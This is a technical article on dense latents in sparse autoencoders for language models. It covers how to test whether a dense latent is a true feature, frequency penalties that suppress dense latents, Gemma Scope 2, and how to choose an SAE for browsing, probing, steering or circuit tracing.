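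A simple calculation shows when a dense subspace should be hard to divide correctly. Suppose that the model has two independent signals along perpendicular directions, each nonzero on a fraction q of tokens, and that the SAE represents each direction with an opposite pair. If the SAE finds the correct directions, it uses an average of 2q active latents. If it rotates both directions within their plane, it generally needs two latents whenever either signal is nonzero, so the average is

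2(1 − (1 − q)²) = 2q(2 − q)

The rotated solution therefore uses 2 − q times as many active latents as the correct one. At q = 0.01 it uses almost twice as many, so limiting L0 strongly favours the correct directions. The excess falls to 70 percent at q = 0.3 and 5 percent at q = 0.95. At q = 1, when both signals are always present, the two solutions use the same number of latents, so limiting L0 favours neither.

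This suggests that density alone doesn't make a latent arbitrary. For an opposite pair, what matters is the sum of the two densities. A pair that covers nearly every token could easily have the wrong direction, while an unpaired latent with a density of 0.16 should be easier to learn correctly. If this explanation is right, agreement between seeds should fall as a pair's combined density approaches 1. Researchers could test this on any set of SAEs that differ only in their seed.

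Agreement between seeds depends partly on the training loss, so it doesn't prove that a latent is a feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with L0 close to 60. The share of latents that almost never recurred across seeds was 0.3 percent with ReLU and an L1 penalty, compared with 9.8 percent with TopK. The L1 SAE nevertheless explained less of the variance (83 percent, compared with 89 percent for TopK). A penalty can make every run learn the same directions even if the model doesn't use them. Recurrence across several types of SAE is therefore stronger evidence that a latent is a feature than recurrence across many runs of one type.

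### Three readings of a dense latent

The evidence allows three interpretations of any given dense latent. It may be a true dense feature, whose direction represents a quantity that the model computes and uses on many tokens. It may be part of an arbitrary basis for a dense subspace, where the subspace carries real information but the latent's own direction has no special role. Or it may be a noisy sum of sparse features that the SAE failed to separate. Sun and colleagues accept that some of their dense latents may be arbitrary directions or noisy sums.

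Each reading predicts different results:

| Reading | Does the latent recur in other runs? | What does changing its direction do? | Can sparse latents account for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dense feature | Yes | Has a specific effect that other directions in the dense subspace lack | No |
| Arbitrary basis | No, but the subspace does | Has an effect much like that of other directions in the subspace | No |
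| Noisy sum of sparse features | Sometimes | Combines the effects of several features | Yes |

The first test is to train several SAEs that differ only in their random seed, look for a match for each dense latent in the other SAEs, and measure the angles between the subspaces their dense latents span. If the subspaces agree but the individual latents do not, the choice of basis within the subspace is probably arbitrary. A latent that recurs across seeds could still be a noisy sum of many sparse features, because different SAEs may find the same component that those features share.

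The second test is to intervene on the latent's direction and on random directions in the same dense subspace, with changes of equal size. If the latent is a true feature, its direction should have a stronger or more specific effect than most others in the subspace. Comparing the latent only with random sparse latents would not be enough, because any direction in a subspace with large activations might have a big effect.

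The third test checks whether the dense latent is a noisy sum of sparse features. A researcher can fit a regression that predicts the activation's projection onto the latent's direction from the sparse latents alone, then check the predictions on new text. Accurate predictions suggest a noisy sum, but sparse latents can also correlate with a true dense feature. For example, latents for titles and opening phrases would partly predict position in a document. Training a much wider dictionary helps to separate the two cases. A noisy sum should break up once the SAE has enough latents to represent its parts, while a true dense feature should remain.

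The two densest latents in GPT-2 are position latents that recurred in SAEs with different numbers of latents, which is some evidence that they are not noisy sums. They also have a clear meaning, but nobody has shown that the model uses these exact directions.

The pair of opposite latents that affects entropy in Gemma 2 2B is the best candidate for a true dense feature. Its effect stood out even among nullspace latents. Most of those are dense, so this comparison is close to the second test. There is no evidence yet on whether SAEs trained with other seeds find the same pair.

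Sentence and paragraph latents are better candidates for an arbitrary basis, since each may mix the distance from the last period with the distance from the last newline. Evidence for this would be that several dense latents combined predict each distance much better than any single latent does.

Meaningful-word latents could be noisy sums of features for nouns, verbs and other types of word. But the model might also use a general signal for words that carry meaning, in which case the direction these words share would itself be a feature. Changing each word's activation only along that direction would test whether later layers respond to it.

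The PC1 pair is harder to classify as a feature or a training failure. It appears across a range of dictionary sizes and L0 values, so its direction does not seem arbitrary, but several signals could contribute to the variance along PC1. Intervening on the pair and on other directions in the dense subspace, then comparing the effects, would be more informative than reading more of the contexts in which the pair fires.

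Comparing latents across training seeds is the best first step for the many dense latents that fit no known class. It requires no guess about what a latent means, and it can identify latents that are not worth interpreting individually.

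## Deciding whether to suppress dense latents

Developers have to choose a training loss before anyone knows which of the resulting dense latents are features. Google DeepMind's original Gemma Scope SAEs have dense latents, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained its later *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs for Gemma 3 models with a penalty that removes dense latents.

The penalty removes dense latents while only slightly worsening reconstruction. It is much less certain that the resulting SAE describes the language model better, so the right choice depends on what the SAE is for.

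### The frequency penalty

The idea comes from *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith. It is a section of a March 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on negative results for SAEs.

The usual JumpReLU loss adds a fixed amount each time a latent fires. Averaged over a batch, this gives

L0 penalty = λ Σᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the density of latent i in that batch. One latent with a density of 0.3 costs exactly as much as 300 latents with a density of 0.001. Smith and colleagues added a term proportional to the mean squared density, which can be written as

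frequency penalty = λ Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ² / p₀)

The constant p₀ is the density at which the two terms are equal. The penalty is almost unchanged for latents much rarer than p₀ and grows with the square of the density for latents much denser than p₀. Its gradient with respect to the density of latent i is λ(1 + 2pᵢ/p₀).

Smith and colleagues tried two values of p₀ to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10 percent of tokens. The table uses 0.1 and 0.01 as examples, and its last row omits the linear term.

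| Penalty | Gradient at density 0.001 | Gradient at density 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | λ | λ | 1 |
| Frequency penalty, p₀ = 0.1 | 1.02λ | 7λ | 6.9 |
| Frequency penalty, p₀ = 0.01 | 1.2λ | 61λ | 51 |
| Squared term only, p₀ = 0.1 | 0.02λ | 6λ | 300 |

The squared term alone barely penalises rare latents, though it looks simpler. For a fixed average density, minimising the squared term is the same as minimising the variance of the densities, so training would remove very rare latents as well as very dense ones. Keeping the linear term leaves the lower part of the density histogram mostly unchanged.

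In these SAEs, the penalty's gradient reaches only the latents' thresholds, so the penalty raises the threshold of a latent that fires too often. This switches off the latent's weakest activations first. The threshold settles where the weakest remaining activations reduce the reconstruction error by about as much as they add to the penalty. With p₀ = 0.1 and a density of 0.3, those activations have to reduce the error by seven times as much as they would under the L0 penalty.

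### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data. They compared the new penalty with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty largely eliminated the dense latents without noticeably changing the rest of the histogram. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

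In the interpretability test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent from example texts, then used it to estimate how strongly the latent would fire on new texts. Each latent's score was the rank correlation between the estimated and true strengths. The average scores showed no clear pattern, although Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher than the JumpReLU variants.

Weighting each latent's score by its density gave a clearer result. The new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU, but Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. Scores fell as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs, but with the new penalty they started to rise again beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues could not explain this later rise.

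Some fairly dense, interpretable latents remained at every sparsity level. This makes sense because the penalty depends on density, and the threshold balances that penalty against reconstruction error. A dense latent can remain if it reduces the error enough, whether or not it is interpretable.

### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with uniform averages by imagining an SAE that scores well but is nearly useless. Suppose the SAE has M latents and the activations have N coordinates, with M much larger than N. If N latents reconstruct the whole activation and each of the others detects one specific pair of adjacent tokens, almost every sampled latent will be easy to explain, and the N latents that do the reconstruction will hardly affect the average.

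They recommend also reporting a frequency-weighted score:

weighted score = (Σᵢ pᵢ aᵢ) / (Σᵢ pᵢ)

where aᵢ is the interpretability score of latent i. This is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all firings, so it better reflects what someone sees when they look up the active latents on an ordinary piece of text.

Consider an SAE with 990 sparse latents, each with a density of 0.01 and a score of 0.8, and 10 dense latents, each with a density of 0.4 and a score of 0.1. Suppose training replaces each dense latent with 40 latents that each have a density of 0.01 and never fire together.

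| SAE | Uniform average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| With 10 dense latents | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Dense latents split, each piece scores 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Dense latents split, each piece scores 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

L0 is 13.9 in all three cases. In the first, the dense latents are 1 percent of the dictionary but account for 29 percent of the firings. The uniform average gives them little weight, and it falls when they are split, even if the pieces are much easier to interpret. The weighted average stays the same if the pieces are as hard to interpret as the original and rises only if they are easier.

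Weighting latents by how often they fire makes sampling harder because a few latents have so much influence on the overall score. It is better to score every dense latent and a random sample of the others, then combine the two groups in proportion to their share of all firings. The weights also depend on the text, so a score measured on chat data is not comparable with one measured on web pages.

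### The objection to splitting dense latents

A higher weighted score shows that the latents are easier to explain, but not that they better match what the model uses. The commenter who raised this concern suggested that dense latents might be basis directions of a dense subspace, and that splitting them could make the SAE a worse description of the model.

For example, suppose a model tracks how far it is into a document along one direction, and an SAE represents this with a latent that rises gradually. If no latent can have a density above 0.1, the SAE needs at least ten latents to represent position on every token. They might divide the document into ranges, such as the first and second tenths. Each latent would be easy to explain, but the dictionary would no longer show that the model tracks position along a single direction.

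Dividing a dense latent this way lowers the penalty even if it doesn't improve reconstruction. With p₀ = 0.1, one latent with a density of 0.3 adds 1.2λ to the loss. Three latents with a density of 0.1 that together cover the same tokens add 0.6λ, and thirty with a density of 0.01 add 0.33λ. L0 is the same in each case, and an SAE with 131,000 latents can easily use thirty for this.

The commenter also asked why the spread of densities should matter. The usual sparsity loss can be justified by how briefly one can describe the activations, but the new term seemed ad hoc to the commenter. One author replied that something pathological like this was "pretty plausible", and that the team had released the penalty as an idea others might find useful, without claiming that it was a better method. Another author agreed that the penalty might have the wrong target but defended ad hoc training methods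 in general, arguing that they often work well when the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The commenter accepted that principle but doubted that automatic interpretability scores measure what researchers care about.

The doubt is reasonable, because those scores were the main evidence that the penalty helped. Smith and colleagues had already raised the same concerns in their conclusions. They were unsure whether dense latents should be removed, and warned that the penalty might just split them into rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret. They suspected that Gated SAEs might do this too. They had not tested the penalised SAEs on tasks such as steering or probing.

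Sun and colleagues later made a similar criticism. They argue that their results challenge attempts to remove dense latents with ad hoc penalties, and call for methods that can find non-sparse features. Rajamanoharan is an author of both works.

The evidence against losing the dense subspace is stronger than the evidence against dividing it differently. The original latents' instability between seeds in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* suggests that they are an arbitrary basis. If so, replacing them does not destroy any true features. But the penalty does not favour the directions that the model uses, so the replacements could be just as arbitrary and more numerous.

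The subspace test suggested for Gated SAEs would also show whether a penalised SAE has dropped the dense signal or split it among several latents. If the SAE has split the signal, training another with a different seed would show whether the same pieces recur.

### Gemma Scope 2 and Matryoshka SAEs

Google DeepMind gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after the March 2025 post but kept the idea of penalising dense latents. In Gemma Scope 2, the main sparsity penalty keeps the number of active latents near a target T:

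λ (2/T) (number of active latents − T)²

This does not control the density of any one latent, so McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on high-frequency latents. With a version they call aggressive, they found no latents with a density above 10 percent in 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens. The main penalty also increases when too few latents are active, so sparser latents probably activate in place of the dense ones.

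The result is more drastic than in the earlier experiment, where some fairly dense latents survived. For Gemma 2 2B, the original Gemma Scope has a pair of dense latents that affects the model's confidence. If Gemma 3 has a similar signal, Gemma Scope 2 would have to split it across several latents or leave it out. So the absence of dense latents from Gemma Scope 2 is not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals.

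Even with the dense latents removed, McDougall and colleagues found that latents that fired more often were slightly less interpretable in SAEs for Gemma 3 1B. A density of 10 percent is a useful cutoff, but there's no sign that latents suddenly become harder to interpret there.

*a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a LessWrong post about another recent release, takes the opposite view of dense latents. In matryoshka SAEs, the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do progressively larger groups. This should reduce feature absorption, a problem in ordinary SAEs where a latent for a general concept often stops firing when a more specific latent covers the case. The post therefore predicts more meaningful dense latents, mostly among the first 128. One example from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B seems to respond, very noisily, to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions.

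The post also warns that these latents may mix several correlated features. Its evidence that dense latents can be meaningful is an expectation and an example, but the expectation raises the question of whether the frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2, which also uses Matryoshka training, removes useful general concepts. A small group of latents can reconstruct most tokens only if its members fire often, and the penalty discourages frequent firing. Training the same Matryoshka SAE with and without the penalty would answer this question.

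### Leaving dense latents in, or changing L0

The simplest alternative is to train without a frequency penalty and label the dense latents. A useful label would give the latent's density, any opposite partner, its results on the tests for known classes, and whether it recurs under another seed. Users can then filter out dense latents they don't want, but they couldn't recover them from an SAE trained with the penalty. The disadvantage is that dense latents take up active slots, more than 10 per token in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B.

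Hiding a latent from a list leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but setting it to zero could badly damage the output if the latent carries a large signal. Such a latent should stay in any SAE that feeds activations back into the model.

Lowering L0 also reduces the number of dense latents, but it can make the remaining latents mix correlated features, so it is a poor choice if the only goal is to have fewer dense latents. Gated SAEs have fewer latents with activation frequencies above 10 percent, but their reconstruction is somewhat worse than that of JumpReLU SAEs. Neither change shows whether the SAE has kept the dense signal.

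### Giving dense structure its own component

An SAE could instead have a separate part that is free to be dense. Sun and colleagues suggest designs of this kind, and PC1 bypass is an example with one dimension. A more general version would be

x̂ = Dz + c + UUᵀ(x − c)

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors and the sparse latents are trained on what remains after removing those directions. The number of columns has to be small. If U covered every direction, the last term would copy the input perfectly and the latents would have nothing to learn.

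Sun and colleagues' removal experiment suggests choosing U by training an ordinary SAE, finding its dense latents and using the subspace they span. The experiment was designed to find out where dense latents come from, so it does not show whether the combined model would be more useful.

The dense part could be large. The roughly 105 dense latents in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B would span about 50 dimensions even if they all came in opposite pairs. A 50-dimensional dense part adds 50 numbers for every token, whereas an opposite pair uses an active slot only on tokens where one of its latents fires. The dense part also leaves the dense signal unexplained, although it collects that signal in one place, where researchers can look for more meaningful directions.

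*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design that keeps individual latents and divides the dictionary into a core and the rest. In the "dense core" version, BatchTopK limits only the latents outside the core, so core latents can fire often without taking slots from the others. The total L0 includes both groups. If 50 core latents each fired on half of all tokens and the others had a budget of 64, the total would be 25 + 64 = 89. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary SAE whose L0 is also 89.

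Signed latents, like those in *AbsTopK*, are a smaller change. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (abstract in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*) proposes a version for Gated SAEs. Replacing each pair of opposite latents with one signed latent saves a latent but doesn't make the signal any sparser.

Dense components are easier to add to transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Because the input and output differ, a transcoder can include an unrestricted linear map without making the task trivial:

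ŷ = Dz + c + Sx

Here x is the block's input, ŷ is the predicted output and S is a learned matrix, called an affine skip connection. The matrix captures the linear part of the block's behavior, leaving the latents to represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0 in both single-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of several layers. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with and without skip connections.

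### Choosing by purpose

An SAE with few dense latents is a good choice for browsing features, where the aim is to find ideas worth testing. A list of active latents is more useful for this when most of them have clear explanations. Gemma Scope 2 works well, as does an ordinary SAE with its dense latents hidden by default. For studying dense latents, a suite trained without a penalty on them, such as the original Gemma Scope, is a better choice.

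For probing, a linear classifier on the model's own activations is the first thing to try. Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that used one SAE latent were much worse, and even probes that used about 20 latents, enough to fit the training data, did noticeably worse on the new data. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse. This suggests that the SAE had already discarded relevant information, and suppressing dense latents could discard more.

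SAE latents are still useful for checking a probe's training data. In the same project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to be detecting question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. In a comment on the post, Sam Marks argued that a fairer test of interpretability would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. This requires latents people can understand, so a penalised SAE might help, but it would need to be tested against an ordinary one.

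For steering, whether to suppress dense latents depends on the target. A sparse latent is enough to steer a specific concept, and the frequency penalty probably does little harm. If the target varies across most of the text, like the current topic or the model's confidence, it is better to keep the dense latents and treat each opposite pair as one direction. If the penalty has split that direction into several latents, changing one of them may affect only part of the direction's range.

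For circuit tracing, transcoders with skip connections are the best starting point. On one example prompt in Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the circuit's total influence when they used skip connections. Some of the influence then passes through the skip connection's linear map, which has no labelled latents, so researchers should report how much, because an accurate circuit can otherwise look simpler than it is.

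A frequency penalty would not fix the unstable importance rankings that huge-norm tokens cause. Delisle and Tan found that the latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 have between 2 and 66 times their proportional share of total ablation importance, but many activate too rarely for the penalty to affect them. Circuit tracing needs the separate check for alignment with PC1 whether or not the SAE has dense latents.

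When comparing architectures, researchers should report the number of dense latents but not treat it as a measure of quality. They should train the SAEs on the same data and match their total L0, counting any dense component. For each SAE, they should report uniform and frequency-weighted interpretability scores, and the share of variance it reconstructs within the same dense subspace. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained with extra random seeds at four layers of each model, for one combination of width and L0, so researchers can use them to check whether the latents that replace dense ones recur between runs.
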